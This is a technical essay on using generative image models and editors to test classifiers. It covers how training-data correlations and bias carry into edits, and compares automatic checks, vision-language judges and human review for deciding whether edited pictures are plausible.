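Cohen and colleagues judged the results with a classifier instead of a doctor. As the share of tumours in the T1 set rose, the classifier found tumours in more of CycleGAN's translations of the same 300 slices. The second method gave the discriminator each original together with its translation, and the results were steadier. The third had no discriminator and only minimised pixel differences from the correct scan. It was the least biased, but it failed on tumours when its training set contained none.

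The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its label for any one scan is unreliable. But its errors can't easily explain a trend across 11 networks, because the researchers used it in the same way for all of them. They also saw tumours shrink or grow in slices that the classifier labelled correctly.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, since few people would train on tumours alone. Nobody rated how realistic the scans looked, but the researchers marked some of the added tumours as hard to spot. If an engineer used such a network to translate labelled scans into a new type and test a tumour detector on them, the old labels would not include the tumours the network had added, so the engineer would count it as an error when the detector found one.

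### Glasses that come with age

Attributes that often occur together in the training photographs can also change together in an edit. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity portraits. They used a classifier to score each face for age, gender, glasses, smile and pose. For each attribute, they then found the direction in the latent space that best separates high-scoring faces from low-scoring ones.

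The table shows how closely some of these directions align and how strongly the attributes correlate in the generated faces. In both columns, 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always change together.

| Attributes | Alignment of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Older and male | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Older and wearing glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Male and wearing glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
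| Smiling and male | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Suppose a tester makes the smiling woman older by moving her latent code 3 units in the age direction. This also moves the code

3 × 0.38 = 1.14

units towards glasses. Across random codes, the position along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1, so this is a considerable shift. She may end up with glasses and a more masculine face, though she should still be smiling. The result is plausible, but if the tester is checking a classifier for "Eyeglasses", the old label is now wrong.

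Shen and colleagues correct the age direction by subtracting the part of it that points towards glasses:

new direction = n_age − (n_age · n_glasses) n_glasses

The new direction's alignment with glasses is 0.38 − 0.38 = 0. In the paper's examples, faces edited along this direction aged without getting glasses or changing gender.

The correction also worked on StyleGAN's ordinary latent codes, but not on its w codes. There, the direction for age was already almost perpendicular to the direction for glasses, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along the age direction still added glasses. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee that an edit changes only one thing.

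Shen and colleagues think the correlations partly reflect the celebrity portraits, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. Some of the correlation may come from the classifier that scored the faces, which also learned from celebrity photographs. The researchers could still put glasses on many faces even though few of the training portraits had them, so the generator wasn't limited to the usual combinations.

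### Which faces a generator draws

A biased training set can also affect how often a generator produces faces from each group of people. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on 17,245 small headshots of engineering professors at American universities, and crowd workers then classified real and generated faces. About 20% of the real faces had mostly feminine features, compared with 6.67% of the faces from DCGAN, a simple and popular GAN. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.33%. A Progressive GAN did better: the share of feminine faces showed no clear drop, and 11.33% of the faces were non-white.

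These samples were small. The percentages and p-values for DCGAN are consistent with a comparison of 50 real faces and 150 generated ones. For the Progressive GAN's drop in non-white faces, the same test with those sample sizes gives a p-value of about 0.014, not the 0.001 that Jain and colleagues report. The evidence is therefore strong for DCGAN but weaker than reported for the Progressive GAN.

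By contrast, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, controlled the racial composition of the training sets and found that the generated faces preserved it. The imbalance got worse only with truncation, which draws latent codes from nearer the centre of their distribution to get better-looking pictures. A tester who stays near the centre to keep her edits plausible may therefore lose faces from groups with fewer training images.

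Diffusion models also reproduce the peculiarities of their training data. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a classifier had to recognise which dataset a picture came from. It chose correctly for 77.6% of the pictures generated by diffusion models trained on those datasets, close to the reference accuracy of 82.0%.

A model can change a person's apparent race or gender even when it edits a real photograph. Jain and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to make celebrities look like engineering professors. The model added glasses, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They show examples but don't measure how often this happened.

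### Editors that change the person

Current editors have similar problems. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors with published weights: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The researchers chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied 20 instructions to each portrait, such as showing the person as a senior executive or near a priority seat on public transport. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models scored all 5,040 resulting images.

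According to these scores, 62% to 71% of the edits lightened the person's skin, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of White people.

The researchers also had people rate 500 of the edits on a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher numbers mean lighter skin. People's average ratings for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI models' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. People saw only about a third as much lightening, which suggests the percentages are too high. Their ratings still differed significantly between racial groups, which supports the main finding.

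Lighter skin in a picture can also come from lighting or make-up. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured skin tones in pictures that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 generated from neutral descriptions. When a description led GPT Image 1.5 to draw mostly men, nearly all the people had very light skin. The researchers warn that the link they found between gender and skin tone may partly come from the blush and contouring that the models drew on the faces.

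Seo and colleagues don't claim that biased training data caused the changes. They would have to train editors on different data to find out, and the editors' design or later training could also be the cause.

They tested a remedy on FLUX.2-dev, putting a description of the person's skin, hair and features before the instruction. They report that the average score for change of race, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These reductions seem too large to be averages over all the edits. The average score before the remedy was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62, yet the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. The reported figures may come from a selection of the worst cases. The remedy also lowered the editor's score for following instructions by 0.43 points on a five-point scale.

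### When the generator and the classifier share a blind spot

If a generator and the classifier under test were trained on the same photographs, the generator may leave out exactly the pictures the classifier would misclassify.

Suppose that 5% of the faces a classifier will meet have a hand over one eye. It gets 40% of these wrong, because it rarely saw any in training, and 1% of all other faces. Its true error rate is

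0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

If the generator never draws a covered eye, the tests show an error rate of about 1% (an invented figure), however many the tester runs. An adversarial search has the same limitation, because it can find only pictures that its edits can produce.

Edits that change two things at once can also hide a fault in a classifier. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so X-ray collections often show the two together, and a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. To test for this, an engineer edits an X-ray to remove the collapse but leave the drain. If the classifier still reports a collapsed lung, the engineer has found the fault. But a diffusion model trained on such collections may learn the same link and remove the drain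 too. The classifier then correctly reports no collapsed lung and passes the test, even though it is still detecting drains instead of collapsed lungs.

This doesn't happen if the generator was trained on more varied pictures than the classifier. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, which is probably why Dunn's search could put clouds over a palace and expose the weakness planted in the castle and palace classifier.

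### Separating what the data joined

One remedy, used by Pérez-García and colleagues, is to mark one region of the picture to edit and another to keep. At each denoising step, their program applies the description only inside the edit region and restores the original inside the keep region. The model can adjust the rest of the picture without a description to avoid seams. When they removed a collapsed lung this way and kept the drain, the classifier wrongly reported a collapsed lung, which exposed the fault. The method depends on the two features being in different places. It would be hard to age the skin around the woman's eyes this way while keeping her glasses off, because both changes affect the same region.

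Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, instead decorrelated the directions they used to edit faces. They had people label 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2 so that a classifier's bias would not affect the directions. They then made each direction perpendicular to those of the other attributes. Before this correction, shortening a person's hair also made the face more masculine. Afterwards, this side effect was much less noticeable. The correction worked on StyleGAN2's w codes, although a similar one had failed to separate age from glasses in StyleGAN.

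The researchers generated 8,000 faces in matched groups of eight. Within each group, the faces differed as far as possible only in skin tone, hair length and gender. Five people labelled every attribute of each face, and the researchers treated these labels as correct, rather than what they had asked the generator to draw, because people saw a man in at least one picture that was supposed to show a woman. The researchers discarded 29% of the faces because they looked fake or ambiguous.

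On photographs of members of parliament, two gender classifiers both made more errors with dark-skinned women than with other groups. On the matched generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers made more errors with women who had shorter hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that hair length and skin tone are correlated in the parliament photographs, so hair length may explain some of the errors that seemed to come from skin tone.

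The generator's bias could also explain the difference. StyleGAN2 was trained on portraits of mostly light-skinned people, and without guidance it produced mostly light-skinned faces. If its dark-skinned faces differ from its light-skinned ones only in colour, tests that use them would miss errors that depend on other features. Human labels can't correct this, because people can only label the faces that the generator produces.

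*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) proposes having human judges measure the generator's errors once, after which engineers can use it to test many classifiers. The judges would notice pictures that don't show what they should, but to notice what is missing they would also need a list of what ought to appear.

Balancing the training data is a more direct remedy. Maluleke and colleagues found that generated faces preserve the composition of the training set, so a balanced set should produce balanced faces. But balancing some attributes can leave others correlated. The parliament photographs came from a project that set out to balance gender and skin tone, yet they included few men with long hair and few light-skinned women with short hair. One of the two gender classifiers was also trained on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, but still did worse on dark-skinned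 women in those photographs.

Generated pictures can fill such gaps, but they can also introduce a new bias. A classifier trained on pictures in which few men smile may learn to label men as "not smiling". *From Fake to Real* (2023) warns that if developers add generated pictures of smiling men, the classifier may instead learn the differences between real and generated pictures. The researchers therefore train it first on a balanced set of generated pictures, then on real photographs.

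Hand-written programs, such as the optical model for adding fog to street scenes that Pérez-García and colleagues mention, don't learn links from data, so they can't remove pedestrians just because foggy streets are usually empty in the training photographs. For changes that are hard to write by hand, such as making a face look older, the most reliable test for a shared blind spot is a set of new photographs of combinations missing from the old collection, even if they cover only a few of those combinations.

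## How can one check that an edit is plausible?

The most reliable check is to have several people look at each part of the picture and say whether it belongs where it is. Automatic checks are cheaper, but most of them measure something other than plausibility, such as how far the edit moved or how familiar the pixels are. They are more useful for choosing which pictures people should look at than for replacing human judgment.

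### Limits on the code and the edit

A tester can limit how far a latent code may lie from the centre of the prior. Suppose the code is 512 numbers from a standard normal distribution. The square of each number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum of the 512 squares has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32. The length of the code (its ℓ2 norm) is the square root of this sum, so it is typically about

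√512 ≈ 22.6

About 99.7% of codes have a sum of squares between 416 and 608, or a length between 20.4 and 24.7. Rejecting codes outside this range keeps long moves from reaching regions where the generator had almost no training.

A normal length doesn't prove that the picture is plausible, because length doesn't depend on the code's direction. If we reverse the sign of all 512 numbers, the length stays the same, but the generator will usually draw a different face. Only 0.3% of random codes have an unusual length, so if 1% of random codes gave implausible faces, at least 70% of those faces would come from codes of normal length.

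An unusual code length doesn't prove that a picture is implausible either. One form of truncation redraws every number in the code that is further from zero than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the typical length of a 512-number code falls to about 6.4, which ordinary random codes practically never have. Yet truncated codes usually give better-looking pictures. Truncation helps a tester start from a good picture, but it doesn't restrict the edit she makes afterwards.

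Neither limit applies to activation perturbations, which leave the latent code unchanged. The tester has to limit the size of the perturbation instead, as Dunn and colleagues did on ImageNet, but its norm measures only the total amount of change, so it can be the same for a wider eye and a missing one. Following local latent directions makes long edits more likely to stay plausible on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular picture is plausible.

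She can still choose a sensible limit on edit size by having people inspect edits of several sizes and keeping to sizes at which faults are rare. She should use edits from her own adversarial search, since random edits of the same size may have far fewer faults.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood

The two validators that Riccio and Tonella tested reject a picture if a VAE reconstructs it too badly, but they set the threshold differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training pictures and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the distribution, such as 1%, lies above it. DAIV, whose score also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty, uses a second set of pictures of something else, such as cars if the classifier recognises animals, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. This suits it to rejecting pictures of the wrong subject,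 but pictures of cars contain no information about where an animal's nose should be.

DAIV and SelfOracle both did badly on handwritten digits altered by DeepXplore, which changes pixels fairly strongly. People agreed that 75 of these pictures were valid and 18 were not. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid pictures and SelfOracle rejected 60. Riccio and Tonella explain that the training digits all have black backgrounds, so the VAEs rebuild a digit on any other background badly, even if people can read it easily. Both validators also accepted all 18 invalid pictures, as they had accepted Sinvad's incoherent pizzas.

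Averaging the error over the whole picture can also hide a fault in a small part. In a portrait of 256 by 256 pixels, an eye might cover 800 of the 65,536 pixels, or 1.2%. If the error is three times its usual value there and normal elsewhere, the average rises by only 2.4%, which is probably less than the ordinary difference between two portraits. A VAE trained only on crops of eyes might be better at detecting an eye that an edit has turned into a nose, because it would have to rebuild the nose without having been trained on one.

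Likelihood has similar problems. A normalising flow is a generator whose steps a program can reverse, so it can compute the code z for a given picture x and then the picture's probability density:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

J is the table of derivatives of z with respect to x, and the last term measures how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the picture. In *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2023) combine such flows with autoencoders and say that these probabilities are usually related to how faithful an image is. But for a Gaussian code, log p(z) depends only on the code's length, and the last term does not specifically reward correct anatomy.

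Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that a model can give a higher likelihood to pictures from a different dataset than to pictures like its training data. In their best-known example, a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers.

Simple, smooth pictures can get a high likelihood without resembling the training data. For example, if a crude model draws each pixel independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey, a completely grey picture has the highest density, although the model would practically never draw one. Replacing the smiling woman's eye with a smoother patch of nose could even raise the likelihood of her portrait.

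### The discriminator's score

A trained discriminator is a less reliable check on an edit than a perfect one, which would give a score of 0 to any picture that can't occur among real photographs. The trained one learned to separate photographs from the generator's ordinary output, so if that output never included a nose in an eye socket, it had no training on such faces. It may also have overfitted to a small training set, or it may give a low score to a real but rare feature such as an eyepatch.

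If the adversarial search uses the discriminator's score, it can find pictures that the discriminator wrongly accepts, so a high final score isn't independent evidence that an edit is plausible. Christensen's APT used a discriminator throughout its search, and the praying mantis still lost an eye. The same would apply to any other automatic check that the search has to satisfy, so the tester needs a separate check for the final pictures.

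### Scores for whole sets

FID compares the features of two sets of pictures, so a single picture has no meaningful FID. Suppose one of 10,000 edited faces has a misplaced nose, and its features lie 20 units from the average. That face moves the average by 20/10,000 = 0.002 units. If the two sets' averages otherwise match, this adds 0.002² = 0.000004 to the part of FID that compares the averages.

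Precision and recall separate two problems that FID combines. Precision is usually the share of generated pictures whose features lie close to those of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures whose features lie close to those of generated ones. A drop in recall can show that a generator has lost variety. But we can't tell from a precision of 95% which pictures are in the other 5%, or what, if anything, is wrong with them. Some may be unusual but realistic portraits, while a face with a misplaced nose may count as close because most of its features are normal.

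### Comparing features before and after

Instead of comparing sets, a tester can compare each edited picture with its original. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, did this to check edits they had made to study vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For a question such as "Is the shirt blue?", their program marks the shirt and has an image editor change only that region. They then encoded both pictures with CLIP, a network that summarises a picture as a list of numbers, and computed the cosine similarity of the lists a and b:

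similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The table gives their average similarities for three kinds of question. A picture compared with itself would score 1.

| Change to the picture | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the relevant region | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Light random noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

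The high scores in the first row are good evidence that the edits left most of what CLIP encodes about each picture unchanged. The measure is therefore useful for catching an editor that changes the background or redraws the whole scene.

Similarity can't show that the edited part is plausible. Light noise doesn't move any part of an object, yet it lowered the similarity more than replacing an object did. Turning the woman's head might lower it further and still leave her face plausible. Replacing one eye with a nose changes so few pixels that the similarity could stay high. Wang and colleagues also inspected their edits by hand and rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside its region.

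### Detectors for parts and faults

A landmark detector marks points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Many detectors return the same fixed list of points for every face, so they would still mark a "left eye" even if a nose had replaced it. A detector that finds each part separately is more suitable, because it can return one eye and two noses. A program could then reject any face without two eyes above one nose. But this rule would also reject a face in profile or one with a hand over an eye, and a detector trained on ordinary faces may make mistakes on a distorted one.

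Other programs learn from pictures in which people have marked faults. *ArtifactLens* compared four of these on five datasets of generated people. The main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision now means the share of flagged pictures that people had labelled faulty, and recall the share of those faulty pictures that the program flagged. A trained detector can do much worse on unfamiliar pictures. One scored 0.865 on the dataset it was trained for but 0.611 on another, so a tester can't rely on a published score if her pictures come from a different generator.

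The researchers' own system uses a general vision-language model to check enlarged crops of the picture for one fault at a time, and gives the model labelled examples. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised average recall from 0.435 to 0.906 but lowered precision from 0.817 to 0.755. The table shows F1 scores for different kinds of fault in the MagicBench dataset.

| Kind of fault | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With examples and improved instructions |
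|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 0.623 | 0.849 |
| Animal anatomy | 0.488 | 0.676 |
| Impossible interactions between objects | 0.456 | 0.531 |
| Shapes of objects | 0.401 | 0.403 |

Some of the gap between rows may be because certain faults are rarer, which tends to lower F1. Still, a detector that works on hands may not work on chairs. In a separate test, the improved system scored 0.998 at recognising whether a picture was generated. This doesn't help with checking edits, because an edited picture is generated whether or not it is plausible.

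The scores also depend on how common faults are. According to the dataset descriptions, about two thirds of the pictures were faulty. If that holds for the test pictures, a recall of 0.906 and a precision of 0.755 imply that the system wrongly flagged about 60% of the pictures without faults. If only half of the test pictures were faulty, it wrongly flagged about 30%. At those rates, if only 5% of a tester's edits were faulty, between 7% and 14% of the pictures the system flagged would have a fault.

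### Vision-language models as judges

A tester can also ask a vision-language model whether a picture has an obvious defect. *SalArt-VQA* tested 20 models this way on 475 generated pictures with a clear defect and 356 real photographs. The table shows how often some of these models flagged the defective pictures and how often they correctly reported no defect in the photographs.

| Judge | Defective pictures flagged (%) | Photographs cleared (%) |
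|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 100 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 edits are faulty. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag all 50, along with about 472 good edits. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag about 42 faulty edits and 64 good ones, so people would have far fewer to check, but it would miss about eight faulty edits. Newer models may do better.

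The human scores are inflated because the benchmark includes only defects that three reviewers agreed on. Models also did worse when they had to say what was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected, located and correctly described the defect in only 53.3% of the defective pictures, so a tester can't assume that it flagged a face because of the nose.

Models may also wrongly report defects in good edits more often than in photographs. The researchers showed models some generated pictures to which the defect had not yet been added, and asked them to choose the defect's location and description from a list that included "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 chose "none" every time for 96.3% of the real photographs, but for only 0.8% of these generated pictures. The generated pictures may have had other faults, but the researchers had checked that the listed options didn't apply.

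The judge's instructions also affect which faults it reports. Those in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* tell the judge to flag visible extra fingers, but not fingers hidden behind an object or in a fist. For faces, they list features that are merged, melted or missing. They don't list a sharply drawn nose in an eye socket, though a model might count the eye as missing. They also tell the judge to answer "No" if unsure. This avoids false alarms, but *ArtifactLens* found that models already flag too few faults and do better with less cautious instructions.

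Agreement rates need care as well. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect pictures from AI editing, five people judged whether 300 edits had succeeded overall. Two people agreed 82.1% of the time on average, while a Gemini model agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the pictures and a Qwen model on 71.9%. This doesn't make Gemini more reliable than a person, because a majority of five is steadier than any one of them. Much of the agreement could also be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

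κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.60, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 67% of the pictures. Qwen's kappa was 0.37. These judgements were about whether the edit had succeeded, so they don't measure how well either model detects misplaced parts.

Models can also change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges on 1,196 edits. Telling a judge that most other evaluators had liked an edit raised its ratings. When judges compared two edits, swapping the order of the edits reversed up to 60.9% of the decisions, while simply repeating the question reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. Drawing a box around the edited region, which a tester might do to help the judge, tended to reduce the judge's agreement with people.

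Some judges also rated the same picture differently when asked twice. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the two ratings out of 10 differed on average by about one point for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3.5, but only 0.2 or 0.3 for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. If a tester keeps every edit rated 8 or higher, her selection will therefore be partly random. She should ask several times, show any pairs in both orders, and compare the judge's answers with people's on a sample of her own edits.

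### A protocol for human review

People checking edits need separate questions for the different ways an edit can go wrong. *EditInspector* (2025) asked three people about each edit, with separate questions on accuracy and visible faults. By majority vote, 85% of the edits reflected the instruction and 38% had significant faults. So at least 23% reflected the instruction but had significant faults, which a single question about success could have missed.

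For edited portraits, I would ask these questions in this order, so that looking for faults doesn't influence the answer about the class.

| Property | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Is this person smiling? | Yes; no; can't tell; not a face |
| Realism | Does this look like an ordinary photograph? | Yes; no; unsure |
| Arrangement | What do you see where each eye, the nose and the mouth should be? | The right part; a different part; nothing; hidden from view |

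The last question should also cover extra parts. The phrase "hidden from view" matters because a picture with a hand over one eye is unusual but still plausible.

Reviewers should see edited pictures, unedited generated ones and real photographs in random order, without knowing which is which. Each person should see only one version of a face, since seeing the original would help them recognise the edit. The tester should also include some faces with a deliberately misplaced part, to measure how often reviewers notice it. Huang and colleagues used similar controls to calibrate their automatic checks. They included unchanged pictures to measure false alarms, and pictures with the edit partly undone or blurred to measure missed changes.

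Finally, the tester should report disagreement between raters instead of discarding it. In *EditInspector*, average agreement was between 80% and 86%, but all three raters agreed on only 42% to 57% of the edits. For hands, *ArtifactLens* measured an average kappa of 0.64 between pairs of raters, who disagreed over small, blurred or partly hidden hands.

Discarding disputed pictures can change a result greatly. In Riccio and Tonella's figures, 40% of Sinvad's pizza pictures were invalid, but that leaves out ten disputed pictures. With those included, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. With five reviewers per picture, a tester can report how many pictures were judged faulty by at least one reviewer, by a majority, and by all five.

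She also needs enough pictures. If reviewers find no misplaced parts in 300 randomly chosen edits, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would find none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the reviewers would notice a misplaced part, which she can test with the deliberately damaged faces.

### What a baseline changes

The results of Dunn and colleagues show why the unedited pictures belong in the review. Their judges rejected about 28% of the generated pictures before any edit, and around 80% of the remaining ones kept their label afterwards. If we start with 1,000 generated pictures, then

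1,000 × 0.72 = 720 pass before the edit

720 × 0.80 = 576 still show the intended class after it

So about 58% of the original pictures lead to a usable test, assuming that no edit repairs a picture people had rejected. If edits repaired one in ten of the 280 rejected pictures, the number of usable tests would rise to 604. A tester who skips the first review and takes 80% as the success rate of the whole process will overestimate how many of her tests are usable.

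The opposite mistake is to review only the edited pictures and blame the edits for every failure. Of the 424 unusable pictures, 280 were already unrecognisable before editing, and the edits spoiled the other 144. About two thirds of the failures would come from the generator, so choosing better starting pictures would prevent more of them than making the edits smaller.

### What strict filters remove

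A stricter filter removes more implausible pictures, but it also removes more of the unusual but realistic ones, which are the most useful for testing robustness. Suppose that of 1,000 edited faces, 900 are ordinary, 50 are unusual but possible, such as a face with a hand over one eye, and 50 are implausible. The classifier being tested gets 1% of the ordinary faces and 40% of the unusual ones wrong. The table compares two filters, using invented but reasonable rejection rates.

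| | No filter | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces rejected | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Unusual faces rejected | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Implausible faces rejected | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Implausible faces left | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Real faults of the classifier found | 29 | 25 | 15 |

The strict filter removes 20 more implausible faces than the loose one but also discards about 10 more real faults. It also makes the classifier look better than it is, because the error rate on the remaining plausible faces falls from 2.7% to 1.7%.

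A tester can measure how often a filter wrongly rejects unusual faces by running it on real photographs of such faces and counting the rejections. The false-alarm rate she set for the filter doesn't show this if she measured it on ordinary training pictures. Sending rejected pictures to human reviewers is also safer than deleting them. If there are too many, reviewing a random sample would at least show how many good tests the filter is throwing away.
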